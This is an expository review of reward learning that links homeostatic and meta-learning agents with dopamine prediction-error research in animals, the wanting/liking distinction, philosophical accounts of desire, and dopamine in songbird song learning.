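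Given two slot machines with unknown payout rates, the frozen network tried both and gradually settled on the better one. In a version of Harry Harlow's monkey experiments, it had to choose between two unfamiliar objects, only one of which brought a reward. The first choice had to be a guess, but its result revealed which object to choose from then on. The network also gave more weight to recent results when payout rates changed often than when they were stable. In Doya's terms, it had raised its own step size, although nobody had given it an explicit step size to adjust.

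The slow algorithm had therefore produced a second, faster learning procedure in the network's activity. Wang and colleagues suggest that dopamine similarly shapes the connections of an animal's prefrontal cortex over a long time, so that the cortex can then learn by itself within minutes. RL², the recurrent network that carried its policy from one simulated life to the next, works on the same principle. Its failure with reversed controls showed that a fast procedure of this kind may not suit tasks unlike those in training.

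Miconi and colleagues see their method as a possible extension of this model. A Backpropamine network can store what it learns within an episode in its connections as well as in its activity. In principle, its outer training could discover a rule for changing weights, which could then produce a network with its own fast learning procedure. People would no longer need to design the slow algorithm, but something would still have to judge the results of the outermost training.

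### Reward from bodily need

Control over learning leaves the reward itself untouched. An agent with a simulated body has some influence over that too, because its reward can depend on the state of the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned Hull's idea of drive into a reward function. They define drive, D, as a distance between the body's current state and its set points:

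D(H) = ( Σ_i |h_i* − h_i|ⁿ )^(1/m)

Here h_i is the level of one bodily variable, such as glucose, and h_i* is its set point. The numbers n and m determine the shape of the drive. If an outcome such as a meal changes the body's state from H to H + K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The simplest useful case has one variable, and D is the squared distance from the set point (n = 2 and m = 1). Suppose the set point is 10, the level is 4 and each meal adds 2.

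| Meal | Level before | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Second | 6 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Third | 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fourth | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The food is the same each time, but the fourth meal gives a negative reward. The formula also makes the agent cautious. At level 4, a certain meal of 2 gives a reward of 20, while a coin toss between no food and a meal of 4 gives either 0 or 32, an average of 16.

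Keramati and Gutkin prefer n to be larger than m, and m larger than 1, because one need can then reduce the reward for satisfying another. If n is 4 and m is 2, the first meal still gives a reward of 20 to an agent that is not thirsty. If the agent's water level is also 6 below its set point, the same meal earns only about 11.5.

Might an agent starve itself in order to enjoy its next meal more? Going from 10 to 8 costs 4, and going back pays 4. But the payment comes one step later, so with γ at 0.9 it is worth only 3.6, and the round trip loses 0.4. In general, the discounted sum of rewards equals

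D(start) − (1 − γ) × [discounted sum of all later drives]

The first term is fixed, so an agent that maximises reward also minimises its deviation from the set points over time. If γ were 1, the second term would disappear and total reward would depend only on the body's initial and final states, so the agent would have no reason to avoid dangerous states in between. The homeostatic reward closely resembles potential-based shaping with −D as the potential, except that it does not discount the drive after the step. With that discount, the rewards would add up to the same total whatever the agent did. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) also derives the homeostatic reward, as a special case of a general theorem about turning such problems into ordinary reinforcement learning.

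Because the agent learns values from this reward, it can act before a need arises, unlike a simple thermostat. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which a cue came before an injection of alcohol that lowered body temperature. Their agent learned to warm itself at the cue. When the cue appeared without the injection, the agent overheated, as the real animals had.

Food takes time to digest, so learning would be slow if the formula gave reward only afterwards. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain calculates reward from an immediate estimate of K, based on taste. This assumption would explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes nourishing but contains no calories. It also leaves the agent open to the same problem as the delusion box, because a misleading taste can produce reward without meeting the need.

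For very palatable food, they add a constant, T, to the reward, whatever the body's state. If T is 5 in the example, the fourth meal gives a reward of 1 instead of −4, and the agent eats past its set point. A fifth meal would give −7. Unlike the drug surge in Redish's model, T is part of r, so the agent can learn to predict it and the prediction error can return to 0. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to the dopamine responses of salt-deprived rats.

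### Recent homeostatic agents

Researchers have since moved from small tables of values to large neural networks. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, list agents that see through camera images and control many joints, as well as a physical robot. Some of these agents learn to move their whole bodies without any reward for movement, because they have to reach food. Dulberg and colleagues assign each need to a separate learner and have the learners compete to choose the next action, which seems to help in complex environments.

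In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) studied when such an agent would feed another. In their simulations, one agent could reach food and its partner could not. Some agents could observe the partner's energy level, and others had half of the partner's drive added to their own. Only the added drive, which made the agent's reward depend on the partner's state, reliably led the agent to share.

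In one of these simulations, drive is the squared distance from a set point of 0, and reward is 100 times the fall in drive. If the agent's level is −0.2 and its partner's is −0.6, eating a portion of 0.1 yields a reward of 3. Giving the portion to the partner yields 5.5, even with the partner's drive counted at half weight. If the partner's drive were not added to the agent's own, giving would yield no reward.

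Yoshida and Man also removed the agent's direct access to its partner's state. The agent saw only the partner's outward expression and had to learn from its own expressions how to infer the state. With this training, pairs in the same simulation survived for about 2,800 steps on average when the agent could both infer the partner's state and share the partner's drive, compared with about 340 when it could only infer the state. The designers still set how much the partner's state counted in the agent's drive. An agent that judged this added drive only by its own needs would have little reason to adopt it.

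In these models the set points stay where the designers put them. Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, let one of them move. Allostasis is the idea that a body adjusts its targets to expected conditions instead of always defending the same ones. Six simulated animals shared a world in which food was constant, changed gradually or changed abruptly. Each had a stress signal, C, modelled on the hormone cortisol, which rose when needs went unmet and resources were scarce. The energy set point, I, changed as follows:

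dI/dt = −2 × dC/dt + 0.001 × (0.7 − I)

If C rises quickly by 0.05, the set point drops from 0.7 to about 0.6, so an animal with an energy level of 0.5 becomes half as hungry. Once C is steady, the set point slowly drifts back to 0.7. Animals with this rule lived about 13% longer on average than animals with fixed set points, though the estimate is uncertain (range 0.3% to 26%). Adding a second signal, modelled on oxytocin and raised by friendly contact, increased the advantage to about 29%.

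Length of life is the right measure here because an animal can improve Khan's other measure, its distance from its set points, by lowering the target. The result shows that a moving set point can be useful. However, these animals do not learn from reward. A fixed formula picks whichever action best fits their needs and surroundings. Khan also wrote the rule that moves the set point and chose the level to which it returns.

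### Letting the set points move too

In these designs, an agent can control how it learns or the bodily state that generates its reward, but the standard of success still comes from outside the agent. The outer training in Backpropamine and in Wang and colleagues' model uses rewards that the researchers defined, and homeostatic agents start with set points that they did not choose. Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points and the shape of the drive as products of evolution, which would mean that the reward is generated inside the agent by a standard that evolution set.

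Giving a homeostatic agent control over its set point would be easy but probably a mistake. In the example with meals, an agent at level 4 could move its set point from 10 to 4. Its drive would fall from 36 to 0, and it would receive a reward of 36, the same as for the first three meals combined, while remaining just as short of food. A designer could prevent this by giving no reward for changes in the set point. But the agent could then raise the set point from 10 to 12 without penalty, and the fourth meal would bring a reward of 4 instead of -4. The mechanism that moves the set points must therefore learn from something other than the reward they generate.

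Survival could provide that signal. In a suitable experiment, each agent would learn its actions from homeostatic reward, while a separate part of its network shifted the set points. Agents with enough energy would reproduce, and their offspring would inherit this separate part with small random changes. Training would use no score from a designer, so the outer objective would depend on which agents survived and reproduced, as in Ackley and Littman's simulation. Belikov's proposed environment, where every action uses energy, would suit this experiment.

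The experiment would need at least three comparison groups: one with fixed set points, one with Khan's hand-written rule, and one that replays the shifts recorded from another agent, to test whether movement alone helps. After many generations, the researchers would stop any further inherited change and introduce a new climate in which the old set points shorten life. If the agents moved their set points to levels that let them outlive all three groups, they would have regulated the source of their own reward to their benefit. If the set points merely followed the body's current state, or kept rising, the agents would have found one of the two shortcuts.

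## What recordings and stimulation show about dopamine

Programmers write the prediction error, δ, into a simulated agent's learning rule, but researchers have to look for it in an animal. They can record dopamine neurons and check whether the activity rises and falls as δ would, or change the activity and see what the animal learns.

### Recordings from monkeys

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared δ with recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey earned a drop of juice by touching a lever after a small light came on. Over several days of training, the neurons' firing shifted from the juice to the light, and by then the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the firing dropped when the juice was due, more than a second after the light.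 Nothing else happened at that moment, so the drop must have depended on a prediction of when the juice would come. In a related experiment, juice that came half a second early or late made the neurons fire again.

Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. They fired in much the same way for a morsel of apple as for juice, but puffs of air or drops of salty water did not set off the same bursts. The signal therefore resembles a single number for how much better things went than expected, with no information about what happened. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that an animal that learned from this signal alone might approach food when it was thirsty.

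The match with δ also depends on how the model represents time. The model gives the light a separate adjustable weight for each moment after it comes on, and Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain keeps track of time in this way. Negative errors are also hard to signal. Kakade and Dayan's *Dopamine Bonuses* gives the resting rate of these neurons as 2 to 4 spikes per second and the length of a pause as about 200 milliseconds. At 3 spikes per second, a complete pause removes only 0.6 of a spike on average. The drop in one neuron's firing can hardly show how large a negative error was, so the brain would have to combine signals from many neurons or use the length of the pause.

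The main limitation of the recordings is that they are correlational. They show that dopamine neurons behave as a teaching signal should, but the monkeys could have been learning from something else.

### Producing the error artificially

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* using optogenetics, which gives chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein so that pulses of light make them fire. They used blocking, the effect that Redish expected cocaine to abolish. Rats spent about two weeks learning that a sound meant sugar water at a port in the wall. For the next four days, a flashing lamp came on with the sound, and the same sugar followed. Rats normally learn little about the lamp, because the sound already predicts the sugar and there is no prediction error when the sugar arrives.

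The researchers supplied the missing error by making dopamine neurons fire for one second each time a rat received sugar. One control group received the same light pulses but lacked the light-sensitive protein. Another had the protein but received stimulation between trials. A day later, all the rats saw the lamp without sugar or stimulation. The researchers measured how much more time the rats spent at the port than they had just before the lamp came on. On the first trial, the rats stimulated during the sugar spent more time there than either control group. Averaged over three trials, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

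Two further experiments tested the negative error. After rats had learned that a sound meant sugar, the researchers replaced the sugar with water in the first experiment and with nothing in the second. Control rats soon went to the port less readily. Rats whose dopamine neurons were stimulated when the sugar was due kept responding much more, and part of this difference remained a day later without stimulation. They still responded less than before, perhaps because the stimulation did not fully cancel the natural pause in the neurons' firing.

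The stimulation might have made the sugar more rewarding, which would be a change in r, or it might have acted directly as δ. To test which, Steinberg and colleagues gave other rats grape and tropical punch versions of the sugar water and stimulated their dopamine neurons while they drank only one of the two. The rats did not come to prefer the flavour paired with stimulation, which supports the second explanation.

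Animals will also work for stimulation of dopamine neurons alone. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, trained mice to press a lever for it. Unlike pressing for food, this pressing did not decline with satiation, much as the drug surge in Redish's model persists however well the agent predicts it. But when the researchers changed the number of presses required for each stimulation, the mice adjusted how fast they pressed. Rossi and colleagues think the mice were controlling how often the stimulation came. An agent that wanted as much stimulation as possible would have pressed as fast as it could from the start.

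Later work added causal evidence from both stimulating and silencing dopamine neurons. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that monkeys came within 20 to 25 repetitions to prefer a picture followed by juice and stimulation over one followed by juice alone, and that their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to the preferred picture. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that silencing dopamine neurons can mimic a negative prediction error.

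Artificial dopamine can therefore drive the kind of learning that an error would drive, but it is less certain that natural dopamine works the same way. A natural burst lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds, while Steinberg and colleagues stimulated for one second in the blocking experiment and three in the others. What the rats learned is also open to dispute. Stimulation might give a cue value of its own, as the equation for δ requires, or it might strengthen the link between the cue and whatever comes next. Making the sugar unpleasant after training would distinguish the two, because a cue that only reminded the rats of the sugar would lose its appeal at once. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which stimulated rats formed such links, including between cues and events that had no value, and the cues did not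 gain value themselves.

### New and unexpected events

Dopamine neurons also respond to stimuli that have never led to reward. In monkeys, they fire at a new stimulus, usually for only a few presentations. *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* (Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues, 2022) reports that new neutral cues triggered dopamine release in mice, which fell to baseline as the cues became familiar. If V and r are both 0, plain prediction error is also 0 and can't explain these responses.

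Kakade and Dayan suggest that the neurons add a bonus to the error. One possibility is a novelty bonus, n, which the brain treats as if it were reward:

δ = r + n + V(next) − V(now)

The discount factor is 1 here. If n is 1 divided by the number of presentations, it is 1 the first time, 0.5 the second and 0.04 by the 25th. The other possibility is that the brain adds the change in a potential Φ, a shaping bonus of the kind Ng, Harada and Russell described. If Φ is 1 for the first two moments of a stimulus and 0 otherwise, the error is 1 when the stimulus appears and −1 two moments later, so the additions sum to zero.

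A novelty bonus changes the reward function and gives the animal a reason to seek out new things for their own sake, like the simulated bird that earned most of its reward from exploring, whereas a shaping bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. Many recorded responses to new stimuli consist of a burst followed by a pause, as shaping predicts, but a novelty bonus can produce the same pattern once the animal has learned to expect part of the bonus. The response to a stimulus's first presentation should distinguish the two, since only shaping predicts a pause that early. Kakade and Dayan did not think the data available at the time could settle the question.

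Dopamine neurons also fire briefly at a door that resembles one with food behind it, and then pause. Prediction errors can explain this response without any bonus. If the monkey cannot tell at first which door it is seeing, and each is equally likely, it should expect half a reward. That gives an error of 0.5, followed by −0.5 when it recognises the door without food.

Mirolli, Santucci and Baldassarre (2013), in *Phasic dopamine as a prediction error of intrinsic and extrinsic reinforcements*, raise two objections to the novelty bonus. First, dopamine neurons respond when a light comes on unexpectedly even if the light is familiar, so the trigger seems to be surprise rather than novelty. Second, animals will learn a specific action that turns on a light, whereas a bonus meant for exploration would only make them explore more. Peter Redgrave and colleagues had argued that dopamine is not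 a reward signal at all, since it often arrives before the animal has moved its eyes to see what has happened. In their view, it helps an animal find out which events its own actions cause.

Mirolli and colleagues combine the two positions by proposing that an unexpected event acts as a temporary reward, which fades once the animal can produce the event reliably, while food remains rewarding for life. They used a simulated robot to test whether this would be useful. The robot had to look at food, reach for it, grasp it and bring it to its mouth. A sensor for looking and another for touching each gave the robot a temporary reward equal to the sensor's activation (0 or 1) minus the robot's prediction of it. The table gives the approximate percentage of tests after 500,000 trials in which the robot ate, first with food alone and then with a distracting object that the robot could see but not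 touch.

| Source of reward | Food only | Food and distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | Below 20 | 15 |
| Eating, plus permanent rewards for looking and touching | 80 | 10 |
| Eating, plus temporary rewards for looking and touching | 90 | 85 |

With permanent rewards, the robot learned to look at the distractor and never stopped. With temporary ones, it was no longer rewarded for looking once it could do so reliably, and it went on to learn about the food. The playroom agent of Singh and colleagues works on the same principle. The simulation supports the idea that a brain would benefit from such a signal, but the evidence that dopamine carries it comes from the recordings. If dopamine does carry it, part of an animal's r depends on what the animal has already learned to predict.

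### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

The equation for δ contains one prediction, an average. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Will Dabney, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed that different dopamine neurons use different predictions. Suppose a reward is either 0 or 10 with equal probability. If one neuron's prediction rises four times as far after a positive error as it falls after a negative error of the same size, it will settle at 8, where the upward and downward corrections balance: 4 × (10 − 8) = 8 − 0. A prediction with the opposite bias will settle at 2. A reward of 5 would then produce a negative error for the first neuron and a positive error for the second.

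| Channel | Settled prediction | δ for a reward of 10 | δ for a reward of 5 | δ for no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 8 | 2 | −3 | −8 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Pessimistic | 2 | 8 | 3 | −2 |

Dabney and colleagues looked for this pattern in recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of reward at random. Some neurons fired above their resting rate for a medium reward, while others fired below theirs. The neurons that responded more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones also needed a larger reward before they fired above their resting rate, as the theory predicts. The researchers could use all the responses together to roughly reconstruct the range of rewards on offer.

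In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (2025), Adam Lowet and colleagues gave mice smells that predicted rewards with the same average but different spreads. Neurons in the striatum, a main target of dopamine, distinguished between the spreads. One type of cell represented the better outcomes and another the worse ones. In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), Margarida Sousa and colleagues found that dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards, so together they carry information about both the amount and timing of rewards.

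These results extend the prediction-error account more than they challenge it, because each channel still compares an outcome with an expectation. But they make the phrase "the dopamine signal" misleading. A simulated agent with a single δ cannot distinguish a certain reward of 5 from a coin toss between 0 and 10, while a brain with many errors could.

### The salt experiment

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge described a harder case in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). A lever slid into a rat's cage, and then an intensely salty solution flowed into the rat's mouth. The rats soon learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that drained their bodies of sodium. When the lever next appeared, without the salty solution, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They had never tasted salt while short of sodium,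 so they could not have learned that it would now be pleasant.

Other experiments support this. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that drank a bitter or sour liquid once they were short of sodium, because it had earlier been mixed with salt, even though it no longer contained any. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* notes that the effect appears even in animals that have never been short of sodium before.

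The simplest learning agent cannot do this. If it has learned that the lever is worth −1, that value stays at −1 until the agent has a new experience with the lever. The homeostatic agent of Keramati and Gutkin partly succeeds, because its reward for the taste of salt would switch from negative to positive with its bodily state. Dopamine neurons show a similar switch. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that their activity fell below baseline when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt, and rose when depleted rats tasted it, with higher peaks than earlier recordings had shown for sugar. But the lever has no taste, so a change in the reward for tasting salt would not by itself change the lever's learned value. An agent could have learned a separate value for the lever in each bodily state, but only if it had been short of salt before.

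The rats must therefore have stored something besides a value, most likely the association between the lever and salt, and combined it with their current need. In the incentive salience model, bodily state changes how strongly a cue attracts the animal at the moment the animal meets it. Dopamine could still carry a prediction error, as long as the V in the equation is the newly calculated value. The experiment also shows how much of a reward function can be in place before it is first used. The rats had an appetite for salt that was ready before they ever lacked it, and evolution is its only plausible source.

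### Rival accounts of the teaching signal

Some researchers think the problem lies in the idea of prediction error itself. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it, instead of predicting forward from a cue. Suppose a mouse has had 100 rewards, 80 of them just after a tone, and the tone has sounded 160 times. The mouse can learn that a tone came before 80% of rewards, then use Bayes' rule to turn this into a forecast: 0.8 × 100/160 = 0.5, so a reward follows half of all tones. In this account, called ANCCR, dopamine marks events worth tracing back to a cause.

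The two theories often make the same prediction, so Jeong and colleagues looked for cases where they differ. In one experiment, mice received sugar water at random times without a cue. Their dopamine response to the sugar grew with repetition, whereas a prediction error should not grow as rewards become familiar.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues replied with an experiment in which mice first learned that a smell predicted a reward, and some of them then received extra rewards between trials. The extra rewards weakened both the licking and the dopamine response to the smell when they came unannounced, but not when they had their own cue. Qian and colleagues could reproduce this with δ if their model represented the time between trials suitably, and they found that ANCCR did not fit. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on the experiment, presents the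 result as reaffirming temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction using the next.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the retrospective account by arguing that the mice may have treated the two cues as alike. If so, every reward in the second condition still followed "a cue", and the association would survive under ANCCR too. Both sides can thus explain the result by adding an assumption about how mice represent the task.

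*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn from each reward in proportion to the time since the last one. If rewards come ten times further apart, mice learn about ten times as much from each, so the total time needed to learn stays the same. The standard temporal-difference model cannot explain this because it leaves out the time between trials. One could add a step size that grows with the interval, but that rule would need its own explanation.

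Luke Coddington and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* that dopamine sets the step size. They tracked the face and body movements of mice as they learned that a tone meant water. The size of a mouse's first dopamine responses to water was related to how its behaviour later developed, but not to how strongly its dopamine neurons came to respond to the tone. When the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons at close to natural strength, the effects matched a model in which dopamine controls how fast the policy changes and something else determines the direction. M in Backpropamine can similarly set the size of a change, although a negative M also reverses it.

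The extinction experiments of Steinberg and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the simplest form of this account. If dopamine only sped up learning, stimulating dopamine neurons when the sugar failed to arrive should have made the rats give up sooner, but they kept trying for longer. Coddington and colleagues could reply that this stimulation was far stronger and longer than natural dopamine activity. Both results could also be right if large amounts of dopamine have an effect that ordinary amounts don't.

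In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues report a different kind of prediction error. Mice chose left or right according to the pitch of a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the part furthest back, responded to movement, and more strongly when the movement was less predictable from the sound. If a mouse has moved left 30% of the time after a sound, the error when it moves left again is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, whether or not a reward follows. Such a signal strengthens whatever the animal tends to do, so on its own it would turn mistakes into habits. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that it consolidates actions that ordinary reward errors, signalled elsewhere, have already selected.

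### The dispute in 2026

The strongest recent support for the original theory comes from the circuit that drives dopamine neurons. An agent that calculates δ has to subtract V(now) from γV(next), and nobody knew which cells in the brain did this. In a 2025 preprint, Malcolm Campbell and colleagues replaced natural rewards with stimulation of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. Over training, the mice's dopamine responses to cues began to follow δ. The researchers then stimulated one type of accumbens neuron in untrained mice. Dopamine neurons fired when this input rose and stopped firing when it dropped, so the circuit responds to changes in its input. If the input represents value, the result is a temporal difference. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that the finding strengthens the standard model after several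 years of criticism.

The experiment shows that one circuit can do the required subtraction, apparently without having to learn it, but not what else dopamine does. Dudhabhate and Costa locate the clearest reward errors in neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, and note that many dopamine neurons elsewhere behave differently. Even in the accumbens, dopamine can ramp up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, and it can support learning about events that have no reward value. The reward-error account may need only a small change to explain the ramps. If estimated value rises steeply near the goal, say from 1 to 4, 9 and 16 over successive steps, then with γ at 0.9 the errors also rise, from 2.6 to 4.1 and 5.4. Ordinary learning would flatten this ramp unless the way the brain represents distance prevents it.

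Learning without reward is a more serious problem, because the equation defines δ in terms of reward. Dudhabhate and Costa favour neither a quick fix to the temporal-difference framework nor its immediate rejection, and expect researchers either to improve it substantially or to abandon it. Erin Calipari, who worked on the novelty study in mice, told The Transmitter that nothing is wrong with the original data, but that better tools have changed how she would interpret them.

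The evidence for a reward prediction error in one important pathway is stronger than the evidence for any single account of dopamine as a whole. The most likely revision to the analogy with artificial agents is that dopamine carries several errors, only some of them about reward. In most of these accounts, dopamine carries information about predictions or controls learning, and something else determines what the animal finds rewarding.

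### Wanting and liking

None of these experiments measured how anything felt to the animal. Berridge's work is the main reason to doubt that dopamine signals are a kind of pleasure, even in rats. Dopamine's popular reputation as the brain's pleasure chemical is therefore a poor reason to assume that a dopamine-like signal in an agent would be a kind of pleasure.

Rats and human infants both lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Berridge uses these reactions to measure "liking" separately from "wanting", which he measures by how hard an animal works for something or how much it consumes. He and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the striatum of rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without a feeding tube, but they still licked their lips normally at sugar. They could even learn to dislike a taste that had come before an illness. Mutant mice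 with unusually high dopamine ran faster towards a sweet reward than normal mice but showed no more signs of liking it. Opioids injected into small areas of the nucleus accumbens did increase the liking reactions.

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge calls the wanting that depends on dopamine "incentive salience". A cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to attract, and how strongly it attracts the animal depends on the animal's state, as with the lever and the salt. In this account, dopamine affects behaviour immediately as well as through learning. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), who work within the prediction-error account, likewise argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* that short bursts of dopamine help produce the response to a cue.

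The separation may be less clear in people. Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) gave volunteers a drug that raises dopamine, one that blocks some of its effects, or a placebo before they listened to music. The volunteers reported more pleasure with the first drug and less with the second. Dopamine might contribute to complex pleasures such as music without being needed to enjoy the taste of sugar, or it might affect pleasure indirectly, through attention and anticipation.

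If Berridge is right, a dopamine-like signal that draws an artificial agent towards certain things would at most resemble wanting. A signal that only changes connections, such as M in Backpropamine, would not resemble even wanting. Liking would need a separate mechanism, which copying only the dopamine system would leave out. Adding that mechanism would not show that the agent felt pleasure. Berridge puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks because the brain processes he measures can occur without conscious feeling. Behaviour such as lip-licking would not be enough evidence either, since it would be easy to build into a robot.

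### Desire as a kind of reward learning

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder gives the reward system a larger role. He observes that we associate desire with three things: it moves us to act, it makes us pleased when we get what we want, and it makes things rewarding. Most philosophers had treated the first or second as essential, but Schroeder chooses the third. For Schroeder, to desire something for its own sake is to have a representation of it that feeds into a reward signal, meaning whatever signal drives a certain kind of learning. A football supporter desires a win if representing the win tends to produce that signal. Action and pleasure are then normal effects of desire, just as wetness and transparency are normal features of water, whose nature is to be H₂O.

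The theory explains why action, pleasure and learning so often go together by giving them a shared cause in the reward system. A common objection is that a person who suddenly lost the ability to learn from reward would surely still want a drink. Schroeder can answer that the representations would still be connected to the reward system, even if its signal no longer changed anything, but this makes learning look less essential than the theory claims. The dispute about dopamine is a smaller problem for the theory, because if dopamine turned out not to carry the reward signal, Schroeder could look for the signal elsewhere in the brain.

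Schroeder's theory attributes desires to artificial agents more readily than Berridge's does. An agent might literally desire a clean room if it represents one and that representation contributes to a reward signal that trains it. Whether a simple program represents anything in the required sense is a further question. An agent that rewrote its own reward function would change what it desired, so the cleaning robot that accepted a reward of 10 for everything would acquire a new desire that every situation satisfied.

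It would not follow that the robot was pleased. Schroeder treats pleasure as a separate state, which represents a gain in the satisfaction of one's desires compared with what one expected. This resembles δ, but in his theory the reward signal is only one of the causes of pleasure, and the agent would still need a further state that represented the gain. Equating a positive δ with pleasure also gives strange results. A fully predicted reward has a δ of 0, yet people enjoy dinners they have been expecting all day, and someone can calculate a δ of 1 on paper without creating any pleasure. The same caution applies to the units in language models that some researchers have named "dopamine neurons".

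## Animals and people whose reward arises from within

In most experiments on dopamine, an experimenter supplies the reward, usually juice or sugar water. Some learning happens without such a reward. A young songbird practises for weeks although nobody feeds it for singing well, and people spend evenings on puzzles for no outside reward. These behaviours are good cases in which to look for a reward function shaped by experience.

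### Dopamine and mistakes in birdsong

An adult male zebra finch repeats a single song, made up of a few short sounds called syllables, with little variation. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) made it sound to adult birds as if they had sung a syllable wrongly. A computer recognised one chosen syllable as the bird sang it and, a little under half the time, played a 50-millisecond burst of sound over it, no louder than normal song. In ten of the 26 birds, the burst was a piece of the bird's own song from another part of the song.

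The researchers recorded 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), one of the midbrain clusters that contain dopamine neurons. Seventeen of them responded to the distortion. They fired 75% less on average after a distorted syllable. When the distortion did not come, they fired 77% more at the exact moment in the song when it would have come. The birds had apparently come to expect a distorted syllable, so a normal one was better than expected. The researchers could trace 14 of the recorded neurons to Area X, a region zebra finches need for song learning, and 13 of those were among the 17 that responded.

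In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. The table compares the measured changes in firing with the prediction errors expected if a normal syllable is worth 1, a distorted one is worth 0, and the bird predicts the average.

| How often the syllable was distorted | Error after a normal syllable | Measured rise in firing | Error after a distorted syllable | Measured fall in firing |
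|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.49 | 67% | −0.51 | 59% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 22% | −0.80 | 63% |

The rises fit the prediction well, but the falls do not, since the rarer distortion should have caused a clearly larger drop. Dopamine neurons in mammals also signal the size of negative errors poorly. In the Simons Foundation's plain-language account, *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017), the researchers conclude that a bird compares its song both with the song it is aiming for and with how well it has been singing recently.

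To check whether the burst was simply unpleasant, Gadagkar and colleagues played distorted and undistorted recordings of each bird's song while the bird was silent, and the same neurons responded equally to both. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* reports that zebra finches came to prefer places where they heard bursts of noise, although the same kind of noise makes them change a syllable when it plays as they sing it. The sound therefore has no fixed reward value, and its effect on song depends on what the bird should have heard at that moment.

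A reward function of this kind could be as simple as

r = −|sound heard − sound required at this point in the song|

Suppose a bird's standard for one note is a pitch of 650 Hz, and it has recently missed by 30 Hz on average. If it sings 640 Hz, the reward r is −10. Ignoring the value of later syllables, the prediction error is −10 − (−30) = 20. For a bird with the same recent average but a standard of 700 Hz, the same note gives a reward of −60 and an error of −30. The standard is part of the reward function, so birds with different standards can get different rewards for the same sound. The same principle applies to real songs, which have many more features than pitch.

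### Dopamine while young birds learn

The distortions were artificial, and the adult birds already knew their songs. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed six young males from 61 to 100 days of age, as their songs settled into adult form. They used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in Area X while the birds practised without distortion. For 25 syllables, they measured how close each attempt came to the bird's eventual adult version and compared this with the average for the previous 11 attempts.

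Dopamine rose after the relatively best tenth of attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell after the relatively worst tenth for all 25. A good attempt raised dopamine less if the preceding attempts had also been good, as a prediction error should. A signal that only compared each attempt with a fixed goal would not have depended on the preceding ones.

In each block of 150 attempts, the researchers found the direction of change in the syllable's sound that went with the most dopamine. Over the next 600 attempts that day, the syllable tended to change in that direction.

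Kasdin and colleagues judged a young bird's attempts by how close they were to the song it later sang as an adult. If dopamine pushed the song in an arbitrary direction, the adult song would lie in that direction, and the attempts closest to it would still be rated best. The main result therefore shows that dopamine is higher when an attempt is closer to the adult song, but it doesn't show why the song develops that way. A further analysis helps answer that question. When a young bird was adding a sound from its tutor's syllable, attempts that included the sound came with more dopamine than attempts that did not.

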